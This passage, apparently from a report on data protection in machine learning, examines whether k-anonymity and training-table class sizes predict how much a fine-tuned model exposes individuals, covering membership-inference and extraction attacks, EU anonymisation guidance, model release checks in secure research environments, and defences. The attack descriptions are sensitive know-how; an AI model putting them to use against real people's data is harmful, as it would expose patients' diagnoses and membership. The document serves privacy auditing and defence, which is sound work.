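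The precision of an attack also depends heavily on the assumed prior of 10%. Jebreel and colleagues consider this prior cautious because the real share of training records among the candidates is often lower. For a stranger working through a population register, 1% or less may be realistic, and at 1% the precision of the WikiSQL attack drops to 8%. A colleague who knows that someone attends the hospital might start from 50%, which would raise the precision to 90%.

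An attack that performs poorly on average can still reveal, with near certainty, that a few people's records were used in training. LiRA, one of the attacks in the review, trains many comparison models to learn how a model behaves with and without the target record. In a test on one image collection, it identified only 2.2% of the training images, but its false positive rate was 0.001%. If 10% of the candidate images had been used in training, more than 99% of those it flagged would be training images. Jebreel and colleagues consider LiRA to require too much computation for most attackers because it needs 32 to 256 extra models, but they accept that some records remain vulnerable even in models that are not overfitted.

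They also point out that attacks may flag different records after someone retrains the model, and argue that this reduces confidence in any single flag. This instability makes it hard for a custodian to predict which rows are at risk. It does little to protect the people in the data, because an intruder attacks the one model that the organisation released, and the measured precision already accounts for wrong flags.

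### When does EU law treat a model as anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. In 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to ensure that authorities apply the regulation consistently, whether a model trained on personal data can be anonymous. The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that some models can be and others cannot, so authorities have to judge each case.

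A model is anonymous only if, for any person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting that person's data directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The authority must consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to supply personal data about people in its training data cannot be anonymous, so a hospital assistant that answers questions about particular patients using what it learned in training would not qualify.

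The EDPB does not say what probability is insignificant. It lists evidence that an authority can consider, including how unique the training records are, how the developer limited overfitting, and measures of the likelihood of re-identification. Class sizes in the training table are therefore relevant evidence, but not sufficient. The list also includes tests against membership inference, attribute inference, reconstruction and the verbatim output of training data. Passing these tests shows only that the model resists the attacks tested. The standard applies to every person in the data, so low average attack success, such as an AUROC near 50%, is not enough to meet it.

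In July 2026 the EDPB adopted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), more detailed draft guidance that covers all kinds of data. The public could comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Data that meet all three of the draft's criteria count as anonymous. Data that fail any of them need further analysis but may still be anonymous.

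- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person. This amounts to k-anonymity with k = 2 and every column treated as a quasi-identifier. The hospital table fails because rows 2, 6, 7 and 8 are unique.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can link the data to other information about the same person.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about someone. Such a conclusion concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and could not have come from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

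These criteria cover identity and attribute disclosure, and the EDPB states that the inference criterion can apply to AI models when someone prompts them for information about a particular person. To tell a leaked record from a good guess, the EDPB suggests removing the person's record, producing the data again and checking whether the inference still works. For a language model, the hospital could fine-tune a second copy without row 8 and prompt both copies with "82,M,N2,". If both predict epilepsy, the prediction comes from general patterns. If only the original does, the prediction probably depends on the man's own record. Doing this for every patient would be expensive, and because training is partly random, the hospital would need several copies trained with the record and several without it.

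Membership falls under the inference criterion too. In one of the Board's examples, someone works out from supposedly anonymous data that a person called Alex belongs to a rowing club. Knowing that someone is in a dataset can also help reveal other facts about them. In another example, a chart of diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode can reveal a person's diagnosis to someone who knows that the person is in it. In a further example, a research institute argues that outsiders cannot link its table to people, partly because no likely recipient knows who is in the table and the table does not reveal it. If the institute released a model that let outsiders detect membership, it could no longer rely on that argument. The relevant measure would change from journalist risk to prosecutor risk, raising row 8's risk from 1/40 to 1.

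Under the draft, an attack succeeds if it gives an intruder enough confidence, even without certainty, to distinguish people and treat them differently. Success against one person is sufficient, but the intruder has to know which inference to trust. The Board describes an attacker who estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation and gets one right with significant confidence, but can only guess which one. This does not violate the criterion. Skinner objects to overall linkage rates for the same reason. A membership flag with 49% precision is a borderline case, because a 49% chance is hard to call insignificant but may not be enough confidence to act on. The draft sets no numerical threshold.

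The answer can also depend on who holds the model. Law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the EU's Court of Justice endorsed a "relative" approach in *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. A model that only a few researchers can query might therefore be anonymous for them, but not for the public if its weights are published. However, the EDPB warns against relying on an intruder's lack of motive, and accepts contracts only as a supplement to technical protection. Ontario's method counts both low motive and contracts when estimating the probability of an attack, so a release that passes there could still need stronger protection in the EU.

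## Can k-anonymity be computed for a model instead of a table?

k-anonymity has an exact definition for some simple models. *Providing k-anonymity in data mining* (Friedman, Wolff and Schuster, 2007) bases the definition on how a model sorts people into groups. People in the same group get the same result, so nobody can use the model to tell them apart. The model is k-anonymous if an intruder can never narrow a confidential value down to fewer than k of the people whose records trained it.

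### The groups a model cannot tell apart

A decision tree sends each record down a series of branches, such as "lives in N1" or "lives in N2", until the record reaches a leaf. The leaf holds the mix of outcomes among the training records that ended up there. Suppose the hospital builds trees from its eight patients to predict diagnosis, and an intruder knows every patient's age, sex and area:

| Branches | Patients in each leaf | k |
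|---|---|---|
| Area | 5, 3 | 3 |
| Area, then sex within N1 | 3, 2, 3 | 2 |
| Area, then sex within N1 and N2 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 1 |

The first tree is 3-anonymous, although the table it was built from has a k of 1. The 82-year-old man is unique in the table, but in this tree he shares a leaf with two women. The leaf reveals only that one of the three has epilepsy. The third tree puts him in a leaf of his own and reveals his diagnosis.

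In these trees, the intruder knows every column that the branches use, so k is the size of the smallest leaf. Friedman and colleagues also cover columns the intruder does not know. They define a person's span as the set of groups the person could belong to, given only the columns the intruder knows. At least k people in the training data must share each span, unless the span contains only one group, because such a span reveals nothing confidential.

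One of their examples is a tree built from six mortgage customers. It separates sports car owners from everyone else, then splits the owners by whether they are married. John is the only married owner. If anyone can see who owns a sports car, John is alone in his leaf and k is 1. If ownership is private, an intruder who knows that John is married can't tell which of two leaves he is in. The same is true of two other married customers, so k rises to 3 even though the tree is unchanged.

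The definition works because a tree and its leaf counts contain the same information as a coarsened table in which each training record keeps only the values that its leaf depends on. If linkage fails on that table, it also fails on the tree. The tree has the table's weaknesses too. For example, both patients in the second tree's two-patient leaf have hepatitis, so the tree reveals their diagnosis even though it is 2-anonymous.

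Friedman and colleagues used 30,162 of the Adult census records to train k-anonymous decision trees that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. With k set from 10 to 2,000, the error rate stayed below 20%, compared with 24.5% for always guessing the lower income band. But only high values of k kept an intruder from learning some people's income band with certainty. When the researchers directly limited how confident an intruder could be about someone's band, a limit of 85% ruled out any useful tree, because every possible first branch created a group above the limit.

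### How secure research environments check a model

Many holders of confidential records give researchers access through a trusted research environment, a secure computer system from which nothing leaves until staff have checked it. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that staff treat some outputs as "safe statistics", which need little checking. These include regression coefficients, which in practice do not reveal individual records. Staff check every frequency table because frequency tables are not classed as safe statistics.

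A trained model resembles a regression in that its parameters summarise many records. But it may have millions of parameters, too many to check by eye, and some types of model store actual training records in the file. Ritchie and colleagues exclude large language models, which they consider less suited to development in these environments.

Research environments have different rules on releasing models. UK LLC does not let researchers bring AI models in or take them out, under a policy last updated in May 2026. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes how models can be released from another environment after a risk assessment and a technical review. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes 28 recommendations and proposes sorting projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how severe a leak would be.

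SACRO-ML is free software for the technical part of such a review. Version 2.0.1 came out in September 2026. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version under another name. That version let staff set limits in a file that researchers could not edit. One such limit is the minimum number of training records in a leaf of a decision tree. In an example from the documentation, SACRO-ML advises against releasing a model because its minimum is one, below the recommended five.

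The software can also run attacks, but these take a lot of computing, so it includes "structural" checks that take less. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2026) derives these checks from three rules that staff already apply to ordinary statistics.

| Rule | Ordinary statistics | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Residual degrees of freedom | A regression uses at least 10 more records than it has coefficients | Training records outnumber trainable parameters by the same margin |
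| k-anonymity | Every cell of a table covers at least k people | Every training record shares its output with enough others |
| Class disclosure | No zero in a table reveals something about a whole group | No outcome has a probability close to zero for any training record |

The first rule exists because an equation with as many coefficients as records can usually fit every record exactly, as a straight line fits any two points. For a single tree, the second rule is a minimum leaf size. For models that combine many trees, Preen and Smith propose counting the training records that receive the same output "to some precision".

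SACRO-ML's *Source code for sacroml.attacks.structural_attack* does not round predicted probabilities, so it groups two records only if their probabilities are exactly equal. The class-disclosure code also appears to overwrite each group's result with the next, so that it tests only the last group. If the experiments used the same code, their class-disclosure results would also cover only the last group.

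### Do the checks predict successful attacks?

Preen and Smith tested three kinds of tree-based model: single decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, which also combines many trees. They used six datasets, most of them medical, including the records of 1,776 intensive-care patients and 583 people from a liver study. They trained ten models on different random splits of the data for every combination of dataset and training settings. They attacked each model with LiRA, the membership attack that relies on comparison models, and trained 100 of these per attack. Each combination therefore required 1,000 extra models, so a check that took little compute and made some attacks unnecessary would be valuable.

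In the first half of the study, Preen and Smith tested whether the training settings alone predict risk. They learned simple rules from the intensive-care data and used them to predict which settings would be among the riskiest 20% on the other five datasets. The rules were right for 91% to 95% of settings on average, depending on the kind of model, compared with 80% if every setting were called low-risk. Deep trees, large numbers of trees and small leaves all raised the risk.

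Avoiding the risky settings usually reduced model performance only slightly. For random forests on one dataset, it lowered the best model's AUROC on its own task by 0.5 percentage points and the highest attack AUROC by 13 points.

The second half tests the structural checks on 73,610 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. Preen and Smith scored LiRA in five ways. Two scores are true positive rates at very low false positive rates. The other three rank records by the attack's confidence that they were in the training data. Each is the share of training records in the top 2%, 1% or 0.1% minus the share in the same percentage at the bottom. A model counted as vulnerable if its score was above zero. The ranges below cover all five scores.

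| Check | Flagged models that were vulnerable | Unflagged models that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| k-anonymity alone | 84–91% | 47–71% |
| All three rules broken | 93–99% | 65–80% |

In the study's main result (second row), a model that broke all three rules was almost always vulnerable, but the combined check found only 46% to 51% of the vulnerable models. Preen and Smith conclude that the checks can identify risky models but cannot show that a model is safe.

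Most models were vulnerable by this definition, so high precision was easy to achieve. The published percentages imply that 79% to 88% of all the models scored above zero, depending on the score, and flagging models at random would have had the same precision. The combined check improves on that by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, but the k-anonymity check alone by only two to five. The k-anonymity check also flagged about seven models in eight, so it could not have saved the staff from running many attacks.

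A score above zero is also easy to reach, because even an attack that only guesses will flag some training records. In an example from *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), a test with one false alarm per thousand flags one of 1,000 training records by chance, even though nothing has leaked.

Preen and Smith found that only 451 of about 73,600 combinations had a statistically significant true positive rate at the 1% false positive rate, and 97 at the 0.1% rate. Among these, models that broke the rules no longer stood out from the others. Results for the other three scores were nearly always significant and are the better evidence for the checks. When Preen and Smith compared the top and bottom 2% of records, 99% of models that broke all three rules scored above zero, against 65% of the rest.

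The structural results may also cover fewer than six datasets. The settings listed in the paper give 18,050 combinations per dataset, or 108,300 for all six. The histograms in this half of the study show only four datasets.

Brännvall and colleagues classify risk indicators like these as indirect evidence, which informs a judgement about risk without measuring or limiting the risk. They distinguish it from formal evidence, such as differential privacy, which limits how much a model can depend on any one person's data, and from empirical evidence, which comes from attacks. They suggest using indirect evidence first, to decide how much testing a model needs. Preen and Smith intend their checks to be used the same way.

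### The same output, to how many decimal places?

SACRO-ML's structural checks support tree-based models, and Preen and Smith leave neural networks and other kinds of model to future work. A language model has no leaves, so a custodian would have to apply the k-anonymity check by comparing the model's outputs. For example, the custodian could prompt the model with each patient's age, sex and area and record the probability it gives each diagnosis.

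Patients with identical prompts get identical probabilities, but patients with different prompts almost never do, because each probability can take a huge number of values. Without rounding, the classes are therefore the same as in the training table, with 3, 2, 2 and 1 patients, so k is 1. In a table with many columns, nearly every row would be in a class of its own.

The public model would also have a k of 1 before the hospital fine-tuned it. It has never been trained on row 8, but it still gives different probabilities for the prompt "82,M,N2," than for other prompts. A k of 1 is therefore no evidence that a language model exposes anyone. A regression can likewise give nearly every person a different prediction, even though environments treat its coefficients as safe.

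Rounding creates larger classes, but then k depends on how much one rounds. The following probabilities of asthma are invented.

| Prompt | Patients | Probability | To the nearest 0.1 | To the nearest 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34,F,N1, | 3 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 51,M,N1, | 2 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 67,F,N2, | 2 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 82,M,N2, | 1 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Smallest class (k)** | | **1** | **2** | **3** |

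The same model has a k of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how the custodian rounds its probabilities. A larger value is meaningful only if the intruder also sees rounded probabilities, as a hospital could arrange by offering the model as a service. An intruder with the weights can calculate the exact probabilities. The result also depends on which outputs the custodian compares. Rounding puts the 82-year-old man in a class with the two 51-year-olds because all three have a low probability of asthma, but the model might give him a 70% probability of epilepsy and the other two 1%.

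A tree divides people into groups once, but each new way of prompting a language model divides them again, even if the service rounds every output. Suppose one kind of prompt cannot distinguish rows 6, 7 and 8, and another cannot distinguish rows 4, 5 and 8. Each leaves row 8 in a group of three, but an intruder who uses both can single it out. To calculate k for the whole model, the custodian would need to combine the groups from every prompt an intruder might try, and nobody can list all those prompts.

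Friedman and colleagues' proof does not apply to language models either, because it relies on a table equivalent to the model, which a language model does not have. A decision tree's leaf counts give the number of training patients with each diagnosis, but a language model's 70% probability of epilepsy does not correspond to any particular number of patients, and some of it may come from training before fine-tuning.

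The class-disclosure rule is also too easy to break. At every position, a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens and gives most of them a probability close to zero, so any model would fail. The custodian could check only the diagnoses in the table, but would still get false alarms. With k set at 10 and 10,000 patients, Preen and Smith's threshold is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. A model that gives a man less than a 0.1% probability of ovarian cancer would fail, although that low probability reflects ordinary medical knowledge. Preen and Smith recognise this problem in tables, where some zeros are facts of biology.

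### More parameters than rows

The degrees-of-freedom rule can be applied to language models, but they always fail it. If the hospital fully fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters on a million patients' records, the model would have about 6.999 billion more parameters than records. The hospital would need records from more than seven billion patients to pass.

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) trains far fewer parameters because it learns the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8, which is the width of the thin matrices, trains 2 × 4,096 × 8, or 65,536. Applying LoRA to two such matrices in each of 32 layers brings the total to about 4.2 million. German and colleagues trained on half of the Adult records, about 24,400 rows, so a model like this would still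 fail.

The developer could pass by applying a rank of 1 to a single matrix, which takes only 8,192 trainable numbers. But it is not clear that the number of trainable numbers should be compared with the number of rows. In an ordinary regression, each record adds one value to fit. A language model that learns to generate rows has to predict every token, so 24,400 rows of 60 tokens would give it nearly 1.5 million values to fit. Many more models pass if we count tokens instead of rows, although the people in the table and the weights are the same.

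The count also ignores how long training lasts. In German and colleagues' experiments, attacks on Mistral 7B became much more successful between the first and third passes through the Adult data. The numbers of trainable parameters and rows did not change, so the rule would give the same result after both passes. The number of parameters limits how much a model can store, but language models have so much capacity that this limit is very little help in determining what they did store.

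### Counting texts instead of people

Research on language models has its own measure with a k in it. Carlini and colleagues defined k-eidetic memorisation in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). A string s is k-eidetic memorised if some prompt makes the model produce it and it occurs in at most k training examples. In symbols, the second condition is

|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

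where X is the set of training examples and s ⊆ x means that example x contains the string. A model that can spell a common word has memorised something from a great many examples, which harms nobody. One that can produce a phone number found in a single document is more worrying.

In k-eidetic memorisation, as in k-anonymity, a small k indicates a rare item that is more likely to point to one person. But k-anonymity sets a minimum size for every class in a table, while k-eidetic memorisation sets a maximum on the number of training examples that contain a given string. A string that occurs once and that the model can produce is therefore both 1-eidetic and 5-eidetic memorised. The advantage over the structural checks is that a string counts only if the model can produce it, so the measure covers both whether a row comes out and how unusual it is, which class size alone cannot do.

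However, it counts texts, and there can be more or fewer texts than people. Suppose the hospital uses each row as one training example. The string "51,M,N1,hepatitis" then occurs in two examples and belongs to two men. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* counts an example once however often it contains the string, so if the hospital instead puts all eight rows into one example, the count drops to one, although the string still belongs to two men. If a patient's name appears in fifty doctors' notes, the count is fifty, but the name identifies one person.

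The count also depends on how the hospital writes the rows as text. If it shuffles the columns, as GReaT does, the two men's rows may become different strings that each occur once. The string also includes the diagnosis, which is not used to form k-anonymity classes. "34,F,N1,asthma" occurs in two rows, but three women share that age, sex and area, so an intruder looking for one of them has to choose among all three.

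Whether texts stand for people makes a practical difference to the protection that noise can give. *Submix* (2022) proves a limit on k-eidetic memorisation for models trained with a form of differential privacy. If an attacker has to pick the right string from m equally likely candidates, and the string occurs in at most κ texts, the chance of success is at most

(εκ + log 2) / log m

With ε = 1 and a million candidates, the limit is about 12% for a string in one text and 41% for a string in five. For a string in twenty texts, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no useful limit. This could happen to a patient with twenty visits, even if the hospital chose ε assuming one text per patient.

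Later researchers often replaced the count with a more precise test of extraction. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) describes k-eidetic memorisation as useful when an attacker has no training text to use as a prompt, but less useful when researchers prompt a model with its own training data to measure how much it memorised. For that case, the paper tests whether the model reproduces a training string exactly when given the k tokens that precede it. Here k is the length of the prompt and does not measure rarity.

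*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) gives a more recent definition that allows for chance, in which a string is (n, p)-discoverable if it appears at least once in n attempts with probability p or more. A row that the model writes once in a million attempts has about a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 700,000 attempts.

Some studies still use the older measure. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) tests extraction on 1,000 sequences that each occur once in a large public training collection, and calls them 1-eidetic. Strictly, a sequence that occurs once is 1-eidetic only if the model can also produce it.

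Testing whether a model's training strings can be extracted needs care when the strings are short table rows. A prompt that asks the model to repeat "82,M,N2,epilepsy" will probably succeed whether or not the model was trained on that row, so the custodian has to exclude prompts that already contain the answer. The model might also produce "34,F,N1,asthma" by combining common values. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original public one would help identify such guesses.

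The count is easier to fix. For each row the model produces, the custodian can count how many different patients in the training table share its age, sex and area. The count is three for "34,F,N1,asthma" and one for "82,M,N2,epilepsy". These are ordinary class sizes, which the custodian can calculate before training begins.

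## Does a row's class size in the training table predict its exposure?

A custodian can count class sizes before training, so they would be an easy way to judge a model's risk. They could set a ceiling on how much the model can expose a person, or predict which rows it will expose most. A short proof establishes the ceiling, but experiments on whether class size predicts exposure have had mixed results.

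### A ceiling for every possible attack

Fine-tuning gives the model information about the patients only through the table. Anyone who has the table could fine-tune another copy of the same public model on it, attack that copy, and do as well as an intruder who has only the hospital's model. The best guess from the model therefore cannot be right more often than the best guess from the table, as long as both intruders have the same outside knowledge and the same public model. Information theory has a general form of this argument, the data-processing inequality. If the model depends on the people only through the table, then

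I(people; model) ≤ I(people; table)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another.

The ceilings for the hospital table are easy to calculate if we assume the intruder knows that the target is in the table, knows the target's age, sex and area, and knows nothing else useful.

| Age, sex, area | Rows | Best chance of picking the right row | Best chance of guessing the diagnosis |
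|---|---|---|---|
| 34, F, N1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 51, M, N1 | 4, 5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 67, F, N2 | 6, 7 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 82, M, N2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The chance of picking the right row is 1/f, where f is the class size. The chance of guessing the diagnosis is the share of rows in the class with the most common diagnosis. k-anonymity limits only the chance of picking the right row, so the maximum chance of guessing the diagnosis in rows 4 and 5 is still 1.

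Unlike experimental results, these ceilings are guaranteed to hold for any prompt, encoding format or number of passes through the data, and for attacks nobody has invented yet.

However, a unique row in an untreated table has a ceiling of 1, which excludes no possible value. The ceiling would still be 1 if the hospital stopped training after a single step and the model had learned almost nothing about the 82-year-old man. In a table with many columns, nearly every patient would have a ceiling of 1.

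The value 1/f also depends on the intruder having no other useful knowledge, and the public model may supply some. Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, conclude that protecting the fine-tuning data does not make the fine-tuned model anonymous, because the original model may already contain personal data. If the original model's training text included a news story about an 82-year-old epileptic man in N2, that model could reveal his illness before any fine-tuning on the hospital's data. Ordinary medical knowledge can narrow a class too. If a custodian has blanked out sex in a class of three and one row lists ovarian cancer, that row belongs to a woman.

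### Coarsening the table before training

The ceiling is useful if the custodian lowers it before training. In the coarsened hospital table, rows 6, 7 and 8 form one class, and each has a different diagnosis. If the hospital fine-tunes only on this version, the ceiling for the 82-year-old man falls from 1 to 1/3, for picking his row and for guessing his diagnosis.

The hospital has to keep the original rows out of every later step as well. If staff test several versions of the model on the original rows to choose one, their choice depends on those rows. A column of doctors' notes with exact dates would also make most rows unique again, no matter how the custodian changed age and sex.

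Coarsening does not usefully limit membership disclosure. The upper limit is f/F, where f is the number of matching rows in the table and F is the number of matching people in the population. k-anonymity does not ensure that F is larger than f, so this limit can be as high as 1.

Most of the evidence on how much coarsening reduces a model's performance comes from older kinds of classifier. In *k-Anonymity in Practice*, Slijepčević, Henzl and colleagues (2021) used four algorithms to make four datasets k-anonymous, for values of k from 2 to 100, and trained four types of classifier on the results. On the Adult census records, three of the algorithms hardly reduced the classifiers' performance, even at high values of k.

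Anonymization reduced classifier performance more on California Housing. With Mondrian, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the records at the median of some column, performance declined moderately up to k = 79 and then dropped abruptly by up to 17%. With Optimal Lattice Anonymization, which coarsens whole columns at a time, a similar drop occurred at k = 12 for three of the classifiers and at k = 6 for the fourth. Ontario's thresholds correspond to classes of about 12 to 20 rows, so a custodian who followed them could get a useful table or a poor one, depending on the algorithm.

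These figures may understate how much performance a hospital would lose. Slijepčević and colleagues tested the classifiers on rows coarsened in the same way as the training rows, whereas doctors would probably type exact ages into a model trained only on age bands. They also removed every column except the quasi-identifiers and the outcome, so their results don't show how much the other columns of a real table could make up for the lost detail.

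Coarsening can also make attacks less successful in practice. *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models* (2020) ran membership attacks on classifiers before and after retraining them on k-anonymous data. The trade-off between classifier accuracy and attack accuracy was comparable to that of differential privacy.

A related method keeps the exact values but breaks their connection to the rest of the row. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) describes how a custodian can group similar records into clusters of at least k and randomly swap the quasi-identifiers within each cluster. In a cluster of rows 6, 7 and 8, the man's "82,M,N2" would stay with epilepsy one time in three and otherwise move to asthma or diabetes. The risk of re-identification is again at most 1/k, but no combination of values has to occur k times. However, the model trains on some false rows, so it could write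 "82,M,N2,diabetes" and attribute to a real man an illness he does not have.

### Training that skips identifying words

Boutet and colleagues left the text intact and changed what the model learns to predict. They worked with BERT-type models, which learn by filling in words that the training software has hidden. Their method lists every word that occurs in only one patient's records, adds names and other direct identifiers, and never hides any of these words. The model still processes them as context but isn't trained to predict them. They compare this to k-anonymity with k = 2, since each word the model learns to predict appears in at least two patients' records.

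In the collection of hospital discharge summaries, 60% of the distinct words occurred in only one patient's records, but these words made up less than 3% of the text, so skipping them had little effect. The largest model, RoBERTa Large, performed equally well with and without the protection on two classification tasks. At a 1% false positive rate, a membership attack identified 31% of patients from the unprotected model, 27% from a model trained on text without direct identifiers, and 2% from the protected model.

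The attack counts how many single-patient words the model predicts, but the method does not train the model to predict those words. A low score was therefore likely, and an attack that used the probabilities of other words might do better. Coarsening a table puts an upper limit on exposure, but this method does not, because the identifying words are still in the input and can influence the weights, as Szep and colleagues found with names.

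The method would also miss some unusual table rows. It would catch "82" in the hospital table because that value occurs only once. In a larger table, each value in a row might be common even though only one person has that combination. Boutet and colleagues also tried listing short phrases, which roughly doubled the number of identifying items per patient. But a phrase covers only neighbouring words, and the values that together identify a person may be far apart in the row.

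Another defence, *SOFT* (2025), replaces the most influential training texts with paraphrases. Paraphrasing is unlikely to help much with tables, because any faithful paraphrase of row 8 still contains the same four values.

### Repeated rows

Rows 1 and 3 of the hospital table are both "34,F,N1,asthma". In disclosure control, such repetition counts as protection, but it also makes a language model more likely to write the text. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that models reproduced training text more often when the data contained more copies of it. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel reported the same year that models generated strings that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as strings that appeared once.

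Both findings come from general text. If the second one held for table rows, the effect of repetition would outweigh the protection from a larger class. The model would write the ten-copy row 1,000 times as often as a unique row. An intruder who assigned that row to a random member of its class would be right one time in ten, so correct matches would be 100 times as common as for a unique row.

However, how often the model outputs a row is different from how much it depends on one person's data. Removing one of ten identical patients from the table would leave nine copies and barely change the model, but removing the 82-year-old man would take away its only example of someone like him. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) explains that membership attacks succeed when a record has a unique influence on the model, because the answers to some set of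 queries then reliably reveal that the record was in the training data.

A larger class can therefore mean more exposure or less, depending on the kind of exposure measured and whether the copies come from different people.

| | Ten patients with the same row | One patient with one row | One patient with ten identical rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| How readily the model writes the row | More | Less | More |
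| How much the model depends on one patient | Little | More | Most |
| Chance that the row belongs to a given matching patient in the table | 1/10 | 1 | 1 |

The patient with ten identical rows is the most exposed. Such duplicates can arise when someone visits a hospital ten times, or when a developer copies the records of rare cases so that the model sees more of them. A custodian should therefore check how many rows each patient contributes, as well as counting patients instead of rows.

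Newer work on fine-tuning only partly agrees with the findings on repetition. Boutet and colleagues found that the identifiers their models predicted most often were the ones that occurred most often in the training data, some of them up to 200 times. Szep and colleagues, however, found that frequency was a poor predictor of extraction. The two studies used different kinds of model and different tests, and neither used table rows. Boutet and colleagues also deliberately trained for up to 32 passes, which may have strengthened the effect of repetition.

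### Rare rows

In 2020 Vitaly Feldman gave a theoretical reason why a good model may have to memorise rare examples. Many datasets have a long tail of unusual cases, each with only one or two examples. Row 8 is the only example of a man in his eighties in the hospital's table, and a model that doesn't learn from it will probably do worse on similar men in future. Nothing in the table shows whether the man's epilepsy is typical of such patients or a coincidence, so a model that learns from rare cases will also memorise some coincidences.

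Experiments on generators of artificial tables support the idea that unusual rows are easier to detect. Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, compared four ways of choosing ten rows to attack. They chose rows at random, rows with a rare value in one column, rows whose values were jointly the least likely if the columns were independent, and rows with the greatest average distance to their five nearest neighbours. For each row, they trained thousands of generators with and without it and measured how well an attack could tell the difference from the artificial data. These are the average AUROC scores for two generators, Synthpop and BayNet:

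| How they chose the rows | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, BayNet | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, BayNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 73.2% | 53.5% | 61.3% | 61.8% |
| Rare value in one column | 80.2% | 64.4% | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| Least likely combination | 79.0% | 73.1% | 74.2% | 78.7% |
| Far from its neighbours | 87.9% | 85.8% | 80.4% | 81.0% |

Distance worked best in every case, and class size ignores distance. A 67-year-old woman whose nearest matches are 66 and 68 has a class size of one, and so does an 82-year-old man with nobody near his age. Distance can still rank the rows of a wide table, where almost every row is unique and so has the same class size.

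The experiment compares small groups of extreme rows with random ones, so it does not show how well distance would rank a whole table. Meeus and colleagues could not easily test that, because attacking one row took 1.5 to 6 hours, or up to 250 days for a table of 1,000 rows. They also trained each generator on only 1,000 rows, which gives each row more influence than it would have in a large table.

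A single value can expose a row. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) studied CTGAN, a neural network that generates tables, and found a highly exposed row in the Adult dataset that belongs to the only person whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands". Of the CTGAN models trained on this row, 92% produced artificial data containing that country, while none of the models trained without it did.

A language model would probably give a less clear signal. CTGAN can only output categories that occur in its training table, whereas a language model's earlier training data already included the name of nearly every country. An intruder would have to detect that fine-tuning had made the country more probable, which they could do by comparing the fine-tuned model with the public original.

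Removing the most unusual rows may not solve the problem either. Meeus and colleagues cite work on classifiers in which removing the most vulnerable records made other records more vulnerable. If the hospital deleted row 8, the two 67-year-old women would be the oldest patients left and might become easier to detect.

### Scores for individual people

Recent studies have started to measure exposure for each person. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients in each of seven medical datasets. They then compared the models' confidence about each patient's records with and without those records in the training data. Attack scores were nearly perfect for a few patients, although the average was close to guessing.

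Records from small groups were often over-represented among the most exposed. In emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) also found consistently higher leakage for minority subgroups. Rows from small groups tend to have small class sizes, so these results are some indirect evidence that class size predicts exposure.

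Exposure also depended heavily on the model. In a collection of skin images, Knolle and colleagues found that no patients scored 95% or more with their smallest model, but about one in ten did with the most exposed model. The patients were the same for every model, so no count from the dataset could have predicted the difference. At best, a measure based on the table can rank people, and even the ranking may differ between models.

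These were classifiers, and most of the datasets contained images. The nearest test on a fine-tuned language model uses text records. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on clinical summaries, posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU legal documents. The attacker saw only the artificial text the models wrote. Sun and colleagues compared the attack's scores for each record when it was in the training data and when it was not, then checked whether five properties of the record, including how unusual it was and whether it had near-duplicates, predicted the difference.

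Records with near-duplicates were slightly harder to detect, with a correlation of −0.17. This fits the argument about unique influence, but it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in rank. Unusual records were slightly easier to detect, but the correlation of 0.12 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Which records leaked also varied with the method of generating text. Sun and colleagues conclude that a custodian cannot tell from the data alone which records are at risk.

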